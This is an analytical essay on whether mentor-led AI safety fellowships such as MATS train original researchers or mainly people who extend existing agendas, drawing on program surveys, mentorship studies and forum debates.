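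The fall in the acceptance rate for mentors matters more for the range of research than the fall in the rate for fellows. When MATS accepted every mentor who applied, it could shape its portfolio mainly by inviting people. Now it rejects most mentor applicants, so it could fill a cohort with quite different agendas. Whether a lower acceptance rate for fellows makes the program more or less original depends on what mentors select for.

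### Settling the project

Fellows may still have some choice of project after they arrive. In winter 2023–24, mentors most commonly shaped their fellows' projects, though some assigned a topic or offered a list. Fellows in the New York University stream could choose a project or propose their own if it suited a mentor's interests. The median fellow reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week, which leaves many smaller decisions to the fellow.

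One of the current streams, the "megastream", works more like a market. Mentors from several organizations share a single application, and MATS describes an opening session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows can also pitch their own. Fellows have about a week to try out the options before stating their preferences, and projects are settled from the second week. The researcher who pitched a project normally becomes its primary mentor and has the main say at key milestones.

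The Anthropic Fellows Program uses a similar method for the whole cohort. In its latest call, for fellows starting in January 2027, Anthropic says that mentors pitch ideas and fellows choose a project, which they shape closely with their mentors. For the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic planned to assess candidates through reference checks, technical tests, interviews, and a research discussion. The office provider Constellation managed the applications. Those admitted were then matched to mentors and projects in a separate process.

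An Anthropic fellow can compare projects from several mentors after being admitted, while a MATS fellow in a single mentor's stream has made most of that choice when applying. But the Anthropic fellow chooses from a narrower range, since every project has to be empirical and fit the company's priorities. A theorist like Abram Demski can mentor MATS fellows studying the foundations of trust in AI, whereas an Anthropic fellow who wanted to spend four months on that would have trouble finding a suitable project.

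## Can research judgment be learned by apprenticeship?

A mentor who limits a fellow's choice of project may, in return, help the fellow learn to choose well. The first reason to learn research taste as an apprentice is that it is hard to write down. Harriet Zuckerman, a sociologist who studied Nobel laureates, called this kind of knowledge "tacit information". Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, include in it the skills of selecting a problem, framing a question and presenting results well. People mostly pick these up informally and face to face. An experienced researcher may look at a surprising graph and suspect a bug, but be unable to give a rule that a newcomer could apply to the next graph.

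Researchers also learn slowly from their own choices. Chris Olah, in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), notes that it often takes months to find out whether an idea was good, so a researcher gets only a few such results a year. *A model of research skill*, which draws on interviews with researchers, suggests that feedback in research is worse than in programming or running a startup. Neel Nanda compares taste to a neural network with too little training data. He says a researcher can learn within hours whether an experiment was well designed, but needs weeks to learn when to change direction and months to learn which ideas were worth trying.

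In a program of 10 to 12 weeks, a fellow can test perhaps one or two choices of research problem, but a mentor can comment on 20 ideas in an afternoon. The mentor's opinion is less reliable than a real result, but Olah thinks it is worth having because there can be so much more of it.

Nanda believes that talent matters but that research taste is mostly learned. He advises beginners to rely on mentors or established directions when choosing a problem, and to work first on skills with quicker feedback, such as coding and running experiments. This advice supports the mentor-led model, in which he is one of the busiest mentors. He has seen many newcomers learn, but far fewer try to learn without a mentor.

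### Predicting the mentor's verdict

Olah and Nanda both recommend exercises for learning more from a mentor's opinions. In Olah's, the newcomer lists research ideas and a mentor rates each from 1 to 10. After some thought, they discuss the ideas they still disagree on. Nanda's exercise is for a single decision and adds a prediction.

Suppose a fellow has trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model is lying. The fellow could next test the probe on a second model, or check whether it is detecting something simpler, such as the topic of the conversation. Before asking the mentor, the fellow writes down a guess that the mentor will choose the second model, because a result on two models is more impressive. The mentor instead chooses to check for the simpler explanation, because a probe that detects topics might well work on both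 models without detecting lies.

The fellow now asks what led the mentor to that answer, then paraphrases the argument and asks what is missing. Nanda considers paraphrasing one of his most effective ways of learning from people because it quickly exposes misunderstandings. The fellow might learn to look for a dull explanation before trying to extend a result, and can apply that rule before making the next guess. Without the written guess, the fellow could easily have found the mentor's answer obvious and learned very little.

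This exercise teaches a fellow to predict one person's judgment, which is useful to the extent that the person is right. In a reply included in Olah's note, the machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Another researcher, Sergey Gorbunov, advised students not to listen to established researchers at all. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's remark but warned of survivorship bias, since we rarely hear from people who ignored good advice and got nowhere.

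*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how much alignment researchers agree. Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, with between six months' and four years' experience in AI safety, rated 135 proposals for experiments written by an AI model. Four people scored each proposal. When two proposals answered the same question, other researchers shared a given researcher's preference only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

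The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher felt strongly confident in a judgment, agreement with the pair outside the discussion rose to 68%. Across all judgments, it was 49%. So discussion helped only when the researcher was also confident.

These figures probably understate how much judgment good researchers share. The proposals all came from the same system, and many may have been about equally good. When strongly confident researchers scored two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, agreement reached 83%, though on fewer than 20 comparisons. Some of the ten researchers also judged work outside their area, and most MATS mentors are more experienced than the ten were.

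Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal and 9% to someone not knowing about relevant earlier work. A mentor can easily correct mistakes like these. But another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. Those questions are unsettled, so a fellow who learns to predict a mentor's answers perfectly has learned one side's opinions.

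AI models cannot yet replace the mentor in this exercise. Baig and colleagues tested models on 92 comparisons chosen for high agreement. The best model, Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with their estimate of 77% for human researchers.

### The T-model and "download but don't defer"

MATS has tried to teach judgment in other ways besides the relationship with a mentor. In 2023 it organized its training around what it called the "T-model of research", which has three parts:

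- **Breadth** means reviewing the literature, collecting useful ideas from several fields and noticing gaps.
- **Depth** means forming hypotheses that can be tested, carrying out the research and setting points at which to check progress.
- **Originality** means working out how AI could cause harm and reasoning backwards from there to a problem small enough to work on.

The name presumably refers to the shape of the letter T, with the bar standing for broad knowledge and the stem for one deep specialty. Training in originality included a "builder/breaker" exercise, in which one person proposes a solution and then that person or a partner looks for a case where it would fail. Fellows could also ask how they would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, which helps show whether the obstacle is a lack of computing power or a gap in the idea.

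MATS has also called the third part "epistemology", and by the winter of 2023–24 it was using "taste". The labels overlap, but the change matters a little because someone can have excellent taste in choosing the next experiment within a mentor's agenda without having an original idea about what the agenda should be. Ryan Kidd said in 2023 that MATS did not aim to maximize originality. He thought good original research came from combining knowledge of many disciplines with technical depth and strong epistemology, which means questioning how one knows what one claims to know.

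MATS also told its fellows to "download but don't defer," meaning that they should learn a mentor's view of the problem well enough to reason with it, but stay free to reject it. Kidd explained the policy in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), a response to worries that growing the field quickly would lower its standards.

In the discussion below the post, Kidd said that if newcomers ignore what experts know, the field fills with naive and overconfident opinions, and people repeat old mistakes while believing they are being original. Kidd also said that the field gets stuck in its existing paradigms if newcomers simply accept the experts' views. MATS tried to prevent the first problem by choosing fellows who could learn from a mentor, and it generally did not accept anyone without a mentor. To prevent the second, it invited seminar speakers who disagreed with each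 other and mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups, although each stream usually shared an office.

One commenter thought even this overstated the danger of deference. The commenter argued that if the field is making any progress, there should be a growing number of experienced people whom beginners ought to trust at first, and that too many beginners were learning from each other instead.

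Programs guard against ignorance better than they guard against deference to mentors. A fellow had to satisfy a mentor to get into MATS, but could easily finish the program without ever disagreeing with one. Sharing a house with people from other streams exposes fellows to other opinions, which may be enough to prevent deference in someone who already enjoys arguing.

### Leventov's objection

Roman Leventov thought this kind of learning would take too long. In *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), he argued that independent alignment researchers need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science, because the field has no settled methods and they have to judge for themselves what would count as progress. Universities mostly leave students to pick up these skills by "osmosis" from their supervisors. Leventov doubted that this works well even at universities, since it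 depends on how good the supervisor is at the philosophy of science, and he thought it would work even less well at MATS, where fellows see a mentor for months instead of years.

He therefore wanted MATS to teach these subjects directly. Of the previous cohort's seminars, only a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing seemed relevant to him. He suggested holding many more seminars on the philosophy, methods and strategy of research, and inviting philosophers such as Andy Clark and Thomas Metzinger to speak.

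Kidd replied that MATS already did more than the list of seminars showed. In the winter of 2022–23 it had held several workshops on research strategy, where fellows practiced breaking problems down. Staff also met fellows individually to discuss strategy, and MATS kept these conversations separate from its evaluations. It would hold more workshops on strategy and originality that summer. Leventov answered that MATS seemed to be doing most of what he had suggested, though he still thought it should invite the philosophers.

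They disagreed less than the letter implied. Leventov accepted that someone joining a team with a clear agenda needs less philosophy of science, and many MATS fellows were heading for such teams. His objection therefore applies mainly to people who will choose their own direction, including those who found organizations. He also thought the field could use only about five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, so he did not want even these people to produce as many original ideas as possible.

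MATS got some evidence on direct teaching the following winter, when it ran seven weekly discussions about AI safety strategy. The median fellow attended four, and more than half would have preferred fewer. Fellows typically said the discussions, seminars and workshops each contributed a small part of the program's value, while 38% named mentorship as the most valuable part. MATS made the discussions optional for the next cohort.

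This shows that fellows preferred working with a mentor to attending that set of classes. It doesn't show that Leventov was wrong, because the discussions covered questions such as how hard alignment is and hardly touched the philosophy of science. Fellows also complained about how the sessions were run. And students are not always good judges of what they need to learn, especially when a research deadline is near.

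### Did fellows' taste improve?

MATS asked the same fellows how much they had improved during the program. On average, they reported gains of 1.35 points out of 10 in research taste, 1.53 in technical depth, and 1.93 in breadth of knowledge. This order is consistent with taste taking longest to develop, but the differences are small.

These ratings are weak evidence that MATS improves taste. They lack a comparison group of similar people who spent the winter doing research elsewhere, and those people might also have reported gains. Fellows also rated their likelihood of recommending the program at 9.2 out of 10, and people who enjoy a course tend to believe they learned from it. But the ratings could also understate any improvement, because someone who discovers how hard it is to choose a good problem may become less confident while their judgment improves.

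Most importantly, a fellow finishing a ten-week program does not yet know whether the problem was worth choosing. If feedback on that choice takes many months, the fellows rated the skill of choosing problems before they had most of the evidence.

Mentors' ratings are also a flawed measure of research judgment. In its analysis of fellow selection, MATS (2026) examined mentors' evaluations from four cohorts and found that scores on different qualities mostly rose and fell together. A single factor accounted for 60–70% of the variation, which MATS calls a halo effect. A mentor impressed by a fellow's results probably rates that fellow's taste highly too, so the taste score adds little information. The scores could also move together because some fellows really are good at everything.

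MATS's research-taste test for applicants offers another measure. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports results for 393 people who took it when applying to the summer 2026 program. Mentors put 47% of applicants in the test's top category on their ranked lists of preferred fellows, compared with 12% of those in the bottom category. Across pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 63% of the time.

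The scores had almost no correlation with MATS's combined rating of applicants' research and technical skills, so the test seems to measure something different. But the analysis checks the scores only against mentors' preferences, and mentors appear to have seen at least some of the results before ranking applicants. It doesn't show whether high scorers go on to choose better problems.

### Mentors and originality in other sciences

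Evidence on whether people trained by mentors become original researchers has to come from fields with longer records than alignment. Ma and colleagues studied 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published more than a million papers between 1960 and 2017. Such a study is hard to interpret because promising students seek out good mentors, whose students would then do well even if the mentors taught them nothing.

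Ma and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing mentors who looked equally successful at the time, matched on 11 characteristics including field, citations, number of students and university rank. In each group of six, one mentor later won a scientific prize. Ma and colleagues reasoned that this mentor already had a skill that the usual measures did not capture, and that students who graduated before the prize could have learned it.

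In the raw data, these students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize as the students of the matched mentors. After adjusting for other differences, such as the student's own citations, the estimate fell to 2.1 times. Ma and colleagues think tacit knowledge may explain the advantage, but they did not measure it directly.

Students also did better when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. The size of the second effect is unclear. Ma and colleagues write that going from no shared papers to only shared papers lowers the log odds of a prize by 1.5, which would cut the odds by nearly 80%, but their regression table shows a drop of about 3, which would cut them by roughly 95%. Either reduction would be large, though very few scientists wrote none or all of their papers with their mentor.

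For about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students had fewer citations than the other group, averaging 28 a year against 37, but they later overtook them. If the same happened in alignment, anyone comparing mentors by what their fellows had published after two years could easily favor the wrong ones.

Matching does not fully solve the selection problem. A perceptive student who talks to six professors with similar records may be able to tell which one has the best ideas, and that student may already have better taste than other students. Students also choose whether to leave their mentor's topic. Those who leave may do so because they have a good idea of their own, in which case telling a student without one to leave would not have the same effect. Ma and colleagues suggest another explanation for the penalty on shared papers, that such papers make a scientist look dependent.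 Prize committees might then overlook people whose research is just as good.

In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?*, Rosenfeld and Maksimov (2022) studied computer science, a field closer to alignment. Rosenfeld's department chair had reprimanded him for publishing with his former advisor, and he could find no research supporting the chair's view. The pair combined a database of computer science papers with academic family trees and citation records to identify 3,401 people who had kept publishing for at least five years after their PhD. They used a clustering algorithm to group these people by how the share of papers written with their advisor changed from year to year.

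The algorithm found three groups of researchers: those who stopped working with their advisors almost immediately, those who stopped over about five years, and those who continued. The table also gives each group's average h-index. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each.

| After the PhD | People | Share of PhD papers written with advisor | h-index after 5 years | h-index after 10 years |
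|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped almost immediately | 1,950 | 49% | 24 | 38 |
| Stopped gradually | 1,155 | 61% | 22 | 36 |
| Continued | 296 | 69% | 20 | 32 |

The first group did significantly better than the others on h-index and total citations, but the differences were modest. Only 30 of the people who continued were still in the sample after ten years, and the gap between them and those who stopped gradually was not statistically significant at either point.

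Rosenfeld and Maksimov conclude that young computer scientists should stop working with their advisors, "the sooner - the better", which is firmer advice than their data support. As the table shows, the people who stopped early had already written more of their PhD papers without their advisors. They may have had more ideas or confidence from the start, and might have done well even if they had kept working with their advisors. The study also leaves out anyone who stopped publishing within five years, which could include people who broke with their advisors too soon and failed.

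Two successful researchers who had the same advisor show how much individual careers vary. Wade Trappe wrote eight papers with the advisor, seven of them in the year after graduating, and had stopped publishing with him by 2006. Zhu Han wrote almost 50 papers with him and is still among the most cited 1% of researchers.

Staying close to a mentor's subject may also help. Liénard and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied life scientists and defined success as going on to train at least one student or postdoctoral researcher. Scientists whose publications were more similar to each of their mentors' were more likely to succeed, but those whose mentors did similar work to each other were less likely to. A young scientist may therefore benefit from learning thoroughly from two mentors who work on different things.

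Having supervisors with very different expertise can be risky, however. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) examined more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields and measured success by the number of PhD students they later supervised. Having several supervisors helped on average, but scientists whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to supervise either many students or none.

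These findings are not fully consistent, partly because the studies measure closeness and success differently. Among people who stay in science, the more independent ones tend to have more prizes and citations, but the evidence on who stays is mixed. Life scientists whose publications resembled their mentors' were more likely to continue, whereas computer scientists who kept writing papers with their advisors had careers about 10% shorter than the other two groups. Both could be true, since a scientist can stay on a mentor's topic without coauthoring papers with the mentor. All four studies also concern academic training lasting years, so the effects of a fellowship could be much weaker. The median PhD in Rosenfeld and Maksimov's data took four years, about 20 times as long as the main MATS program.

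### Copying a mentor's taste and forming one's own

Brian Uzzi, who co-wrote the study of prizewinners, sees the two as stages. He told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that students should use their mentor's tacit knowledge to do something new. Olah similarly suggests that newcomers ask a mentor to rate their ideas, then examine where their own research community has been wrong and try to state the best version of a rival group's view.

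Some parts of research taste do seem learnable by apprenticeship. A fellow who has learned to rule out mundane explanations can use that habit on any problem, including one the mentor thinks is pointless. Copying the mentor's view of which problems matter is riskier, because that view may rest on expectations that other good researchers reject. The fellow can absorb those expectations along with the good habits without noticing the difference.

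The two also compete for time. Nanda often mentors people who are too attached to flawed ideas, and finds that seeing some of those ideas fail helps them a lot. A fellow who spends the whole program on a mentor's idea misses that experience. Olah has met PhD students who bend their interests into something their advisor will accept, which he thinks produces worse ideas and keeps them from developing taste. He advises such students either to move to a better environment or to adopt the group's interests for a while and exercise good taste within them, though only the latter is practical in a ten-week fellowship.

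Fellows also have reasons to keep quiet when they disagree. MATS staff noticed that some fellows avoided telling their mentors about problems, because the mentors also evaluated them and funders might ask the mentors about them. A fellow in that position may learn to predict the mentor's opinions well but never find out whether those opinions are correct.

Nanda also advises researchers to write down what they expect from their experiments, which offers a partial remedy. A fellow who records the mentor's prediction as well can later compare both with the result. Cases where the fellow was right and the mentor wrong give the fellow some reason to trust their own judgment. This could work well for experiments that take a day or a week. But even a fellow who stays at MATS for the full 15 months will have only a handful of results to compare for the choice of a research problem.

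## Do mentor-led fellowships mostly produce people who extend existing agendas?

Mentor-led fellowships probably do mostly produce people who extend existing agendas, at least in the first few years after the program, and MATS largely agrees. In November 2025, in the discussion below *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd wrote that MATS was getting better at finding, training and placing researchers, mostly as Iterators. This is a criticism mainly if the fellowships lead people who could have started new agendas to extend old ones instead, since most researchers in any field work on questions that somebody else opened up.

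Critics have suggested four ways this could happen:

- Programs admit people for their ability to carry out research, more than for their ideas.
- Short programs reward results that outsiders can judge quickly, so fellows accept an existing frame.
- Fellows defer to their mentors about which problems matter.
- The jobs that follow a fellowship mostly go to Iterators.

Any of these could be true without the others, and they call for different remedies.

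### Selection for execution

MATS selects for execution. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, it planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability after that winter. Kidd has since agreed that more and more mentors care mainly about whether a fellow can carry out research, usually in machine learning, and much less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He considers this "a feature, not a bug".

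MATS staff could not easily change this on their own. In 2026, Kidd wrote that MATS's main clients are its mentors, who volunteer their time, and that MATS cannot make them work with fellows they don't like. He was commenting on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programs that bring people into AI safety.

The mix of mentors has changed too. By one observer's rough count, six mentors in an early cohort were trying to work out the basic principles of agency, compared with two in late 2025, even though MATS had far more mentors by then. One applicant with no PhD and no coding skills wanted to spend the program thinking about intelligence, writing, and having their ideas challenged, but most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis.

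Selecting for execution doesn't necessarily exclude people with original ideas. MATS now also tests some applicants' research taste, and many mentors ask applicants for a research direction that interests them. Future originators may also be very hard to recognize. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who revisited earlier ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". This is only one person's judgment, but it suggests that a program trying to admit only future Connectors would reject many of them.

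### The argument about participant quality

Kidd made his remark about Iterators in an argument with Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong. Kidd had said that the bar for getting into MATS had risen with every program for four years. This astonished Habryka, who thought the quality of the median participant had obviously fallen over the last few cohorts. He also thought that by the end of a program, half of the fellows couldn't really say why AI might be an existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). He wrote that recent fellows might be better machine learning researchers than the early ones, but that they contributed less to the field.

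Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He pointed to rising mentor ratings, job placements and programming scores, and to MATS's much lower acceptance rate. He thought Habryka was noticing a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas. Kidd was happy that the average fellow spent much more time on experiments and less on strategy documents than three years earlier.

Habryka replied that the falling acceptance rate did not reassure him. He worried that people who wanted a prestigious career were learning to look like good applicants, in which case applications should rise. He guessed that mentor ratings had gone up because more mentors wanted machine learning skill and MATS was good at supplying it. Kidd said this explanation of the ratings was basically correct, and that he had mentioned the acceptance rate only for completeness.

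So they agreed that fellows had become technically stronger and spent less time on what the field should do. Neither had a direct measure of how well fellows understood AI risk, and the ratings and programming scores Kidd cited could rise even if that understanding fell.

Simon Lermen took part in the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts. Lermen guessed quality had declined slightly and found Habryka's claim "sadly somewhat true", having met people in 2025 who seemed never to have thought much about existential risk. But Lermen believed most fellows were very concerned about it. In a poll Lermen ran, a significant minority had pre-ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the subject. Fellows who were deeply preoccupied with the risk were also the exception in 2023, which suggests a smaller decline than Habryka described.

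Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* offered an explanation for any decline. The first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and had nowhere else to spend a summer. Once those people had been through the program, the later, larger cohorts had to include more newcomers. If so, fellows could have arrived with less background even if MATS never changed what it looked for.

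Understanding AI risk is connected to originality, though distinct from it. A fellow who can't explain how AI might cause a catastrophe can still run an excellent experiment, but has little basis for deciding that a whole agenda addresses the wrong problem.

Kidd also argued that although a smaller share of fellows now showed a strong Connector disposition, the number who did had generally risen because cohorts had grown and MATS chose mentors partly for diversity. A rise is plausible because MATS grew from 31 fellows in the summer of 2022 to an expected 80 in the winter of 2024–25, so the number of Connectors would have risen unless their share fell by more than about 60%. But Kidd gave no count, and any count would depend on a judgment about who qualifies. Habryka doubts that the archetypes measure anything important.

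An average can also hide what happens to the few people most likely to start an agenda. One commenter in the discussion that followed thought early fellows were probably a little weaker on average but more varied, so the early cohorts produced more people at the very top. Suppose that starting an agenda takes a score of 3 on some scale of ability, and that scores in each cohort follow a normal distribution. In an early cohort of 31 with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, about 2.3% would reach that score, or 0.7 people on average. A later cohort of 80 with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 would have fewer such people, about 0.6% or 0.5 people, even though it is larger and has a higher average score.

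These numbers are invented, and the commenter called the idea mostly armchair reasoning. But it fits Lermen's recollection that the 2023 cohort had a few people more impressive than almost anyone in 2025, and also more very incompetent people.

### Pressure to show results

A MATS mentor who attended the poster session at the end of a recent program thought a large majority of the projects were "shallow" investigations. The mentor accepted that deep science is hard to finish in three months, but few projects seemed even to be heading toward it. By contrast, the mentor had spent a three-month internship in 2017 mostly thinking about AI safety, and produced only some blog posts. The internship seemed to encourage deeper thinking later, though the mentor found it hard to say how much.

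Even when a mentor wants fellows to think carefully, their careers today benefit most from a project that other people can easily understand and judge. A fellow who starts from scratch could easily spend the whole three months working out what to ask. This is probably the best explanation of why a fellow would accept an existing framing of the problem.

More time would help fellows develop new agendas only if they could spend it on something other than their mentor's question. In spring 2024, MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for its extension phase. They usually saw their mentors less often, which gave them more independence. But MATS designed the phase to help them produce "legible, high-quality output" and turn their findings into publications. A fellow who has just spent ten weeks on a mentor's question would naturally use the extension to finish the paper.

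When MATS interviewed people across the field in late 2025, some employers said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision, and they wanted to observe candidates for longer. Others suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but yield less research. Such trials might be a good way to hire, but they would leave even less room for a fellow's own ideas.

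AI Safety Camp's teams felt this pressure even when they chose their own topics, so it doesn't come from mentors. The camp's founders had predicted that teams would stay close to current work. But a quick, presentable result can still be original. Alex Turner's MATS stream helped pioneer steering vectors for language models, which change a model's behavior by adding a pattern to its internal activity. Anyone can see immediately whether the output has changed. The time limit seems to discourage new problems that take a long time to formulate, while new methods with visible results can still do well.

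### Deference to mentors

MATS took the worry about deference seriously early on. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* describes how MATS advised fellows to learn a mentor's views without deferring to them and encouraged them to "own" their projects. MATS also observed that fellows spent far more time with one another than with their mentors. A month into the in-person program, each fellow had to submit a plan that named a way AI could cause harm, explained how the project would help prevent it, and listed the planned outputs and deadlines. Several fellows switched mentors during the program when their research interests diverged.

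The switches show that at least some fellows felt free to disagree, but moving to another mentor usually means moving to another existing agenda. The plan usefully makes fellows explain why their project matters, but a fellow could just repeat the mentor's argument. Whether the plan prevents deference depends on how hard staff and other fellows push back.

Fellows have to make many decisions themselves because mentors don't supervise them closely. According to *What I like about MATS and research management*, the default is one 30-minute meeting a week with the mentor about the research, while research managers provide separate one-to-one support. But fellows can defer to a mentor about which problem to work on even with very little contact, because they have usually accepted most of the mentor's answer by joining the stream.

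Habryka sees a danger in this even when the mentor is an excellent scientist. He thinks most MATS mentors who do good research don't necessarily know what is most important for the field. Few newcomers know enough to trust such a mentor's methods while doubting the mentor's priorities.

The large share of interpretability research at MATS in the winter of 2023–24 is a possible example. One critic feared that MATS was sending strong engineers into mechanistic interpretability who lacked the skills to judge how useful it was and so relied on a particular group of senior researchers. The critic thought the field would have been meaningfully worse off if this had continued, and became more optimistic about MATS when it reduced interpretability's share. MATS made that change largely through its choice of mentors, so even if it was the right correction, it isn't evidence that fellows had learned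 to question their mentors' priorities.

Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that MATS itself can also be too deferential. They accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems in technical alignment and bringing in people who worked on easy but useless ones. Kidd replied that this referred to two mentors, that PIBBSS supported both of them well, and that one seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. According to Kidd, MATS had consulted its selection committee, which included experts in the mentors' field, and looked at feedback from past fellows. Kidd had also offered both mentors help with hiring.

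The commenter confirmed that Kidd had the right two people in mind, regretted the tone of the accusation, and called MATS the most impressively well-run organization the commenter had encountered. The commenter still held Kidd responsible for choosing better priorities than the field as a whole, and did not accept relying on a committee as an excuse. That is a lot to ask of an organization whose staff are mostly not researchers. But if mentors, advisers and staff all follow the field's current opinion, a fellow who defers to any of them ends up with much the same views.

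This explanation has the least evidence of the four. It would be fairly easy to ask fellows which problems they consider most important before they meet their mentor and again a year later, then see whether their answers had moved towards the mentor's. The answers might move because the mentor had good arguments, so it would help to ask fellows for their reasons as well.

### Jobs for Iterators

John Teichman conducted the late-2025 interviews for MATS, speaking to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organizations strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day work of running experiments.

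The same interviews help explain the preference. Senior researchers can supervise only a few people well, so organizations can't train many juniors and look for people who need little supervision. They also rely heavily on references from researchers they trust. This gives fellows a reason to impress their mentors and to do work that existing teams already know how to use. If a fellow has an unfamiliar agenda, a potential supervisor would have to learn about the problem before being able to help.

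Competition makes this worse. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, while experienced researchers who could mentor them remain scarce. Among MATS fellows who answered a career survey in the winter of 2023–24, the most popular employers were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which already have large research programs.

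A commenter on the 2024 talent report used a thought experiment to argue that employers' needs are a poor guide to what the field needs. If 10,000 alignment researchers worked on mechanistic interpretability and ten on agent foundations, most of the jobs, funding and concrete ideas for further work would be in interpretability, and most researchers would probably call it the most promising area. A program that trained people to meet current demand would send nearly all of them into interpretability, no matter how badly the field needed work on agent foundations. The numbers are extreme, but demand in a real field also depends on past hiring.

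Employers' forecasts may weaken this incentive. When a reader asked Teichman how well the 2024 report had held up, he said MATS had not formally checked. But he said AI companies now expected AI to replace much of an Iterator's work and were looking for people closer to a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least for Iterators with exceptional research taste.

It is unclear how many new agendas this would lead to. Teichman's report summarizes impressions from interviews and doesn't give the size of the majority. Employers who expect Connectors to become more valuable may not create jobs for them. An AI company might want someone with excellent judgment to choose experiments within its own agenda. That person would need more taste than today's Iterators, but would still be extending the company's research.

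### More good ideas than hands?

Some defenders accept that fellows mostly extend existing agendas and think they should. In a long argument that followed Lermen's observations about MATS, Lermen proposed testing whether applicants understood the basic case for AI risk, without the internet or a language model. Lermen thought people with a deep understanding of AI safety but no technical skill were more valuable than skilled people with no understanding of it.

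One commenter disagreed, arguing that the field may have needed people who could compare broad alignment strategies early on, but that most senior researchers now had more good ideas than they could carry out. Experiments had also become technically harder, the commenter said, because keeping up with AI progress meant working with complex training setups. The commenter added that someone could build excellent tools for alignment research without believing in existential risk.

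Another commenter replied that senior researchers having too many ideas was nothing new, since Evan Hubinger had published a list of ideas more than three years earlier. If many of the ideas rest on similar beliefs, people who understand the problem could still be very useful by working on something else. A third commenter asked what counted as a good idea, and thought the field had very few that were likely to solve alignment.

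The disagreement is partly about what "idea" means. A researcher can easily have 20 experiments waiting that would each teach the field something, even if none of them comes from an agenda that would work if AI became much more capable than people. Skilled Iterators are the right people to run those experiments, but a shortage of them is little evidence of whether the agenda was a good choice.

The commenter who had defended execution later conceded that mentors were likely to be short-sighted and pick whoever would get the current project done. The commenter still thought mentors should have a large say in choosing fellows, but suggested that MATS could balance this by also looking for people who would reduce the risk over the long term. With so many applicants, it could probably do so without giving up much technical skill. That seems right, although MATS would have to persuade its mentors.

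### Extending first and leading later

The most common defense of mentor-led fellowships is that extending someone else's agenda is only the first stage of a career, as the organizers of MATS hoped from the start. A researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute similarly advised early-career colleagues to fit into an established paradigm at first, because they probably knew too little to find an idea that everyone else had missed. They could pursue their own ideas more as they gained experience.

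Kidd said that most of the technical mentors Habryka rated highly seemed to take this view. They looked for research ability and thought fellows could learn strategy and taste on the job. Habryka agreed that people often can. He was much more pessimistic about those who didn't seem to care deeply about existential risk, since they would have little reason to question an agenda that was giving them a good career.

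Some fellows do move up quickly. Alex Cloud joined Turner's MATS stream as a fellow in the summer of 2024, was a co-mentor by the next round, and later led a paper on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up traits from another through seemingly unrelated data. Lisa Thiergart, from an earlier cohort, became a research lead at MIRI. A few alumni have also started new agendas. These cases show that fellows who start on a mentor's agenda can go on to lead research, but not how often they do.

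It is also early to judge. People from the first large cohorts have had about four years, and in other sciences the students of future prizewinners took roughly ten years to overtake their peers in citations. If people who start by extending a mentor's agenda usually become independent later, alumni from 2022 should be further from their mentors' agendas than alumni from 2025, and should keep moving away. If jobs and habits keep people where they started, the older alumni will have more senior positions on much the same agendas. Job titles such as "research lead" won't distinguish the two patterns, because both would produce many of them.

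### Selection or training?

Even if most alumni stay on their mentors' agendas, the fellowship may not be the reason, and an outside observer couldn't tell from the number of alumni who do. A program might admit 100 people, 95 of whom go on to extend existing agendas. If those 95 would have done so anyway, the program only selected people who were already inclined that way. If only 80 would have, it steered the other 15 away from new directions.

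If MATS selects for Iterators, that is a reason to admit different people, or to fund other programs for those it turns away. But if deadlines and deference change the people who get in, admitting more original applicants would achieve little, because the program would turn many of them into Iterators too. The job market could have the same effect on people who never attended a fellowship.

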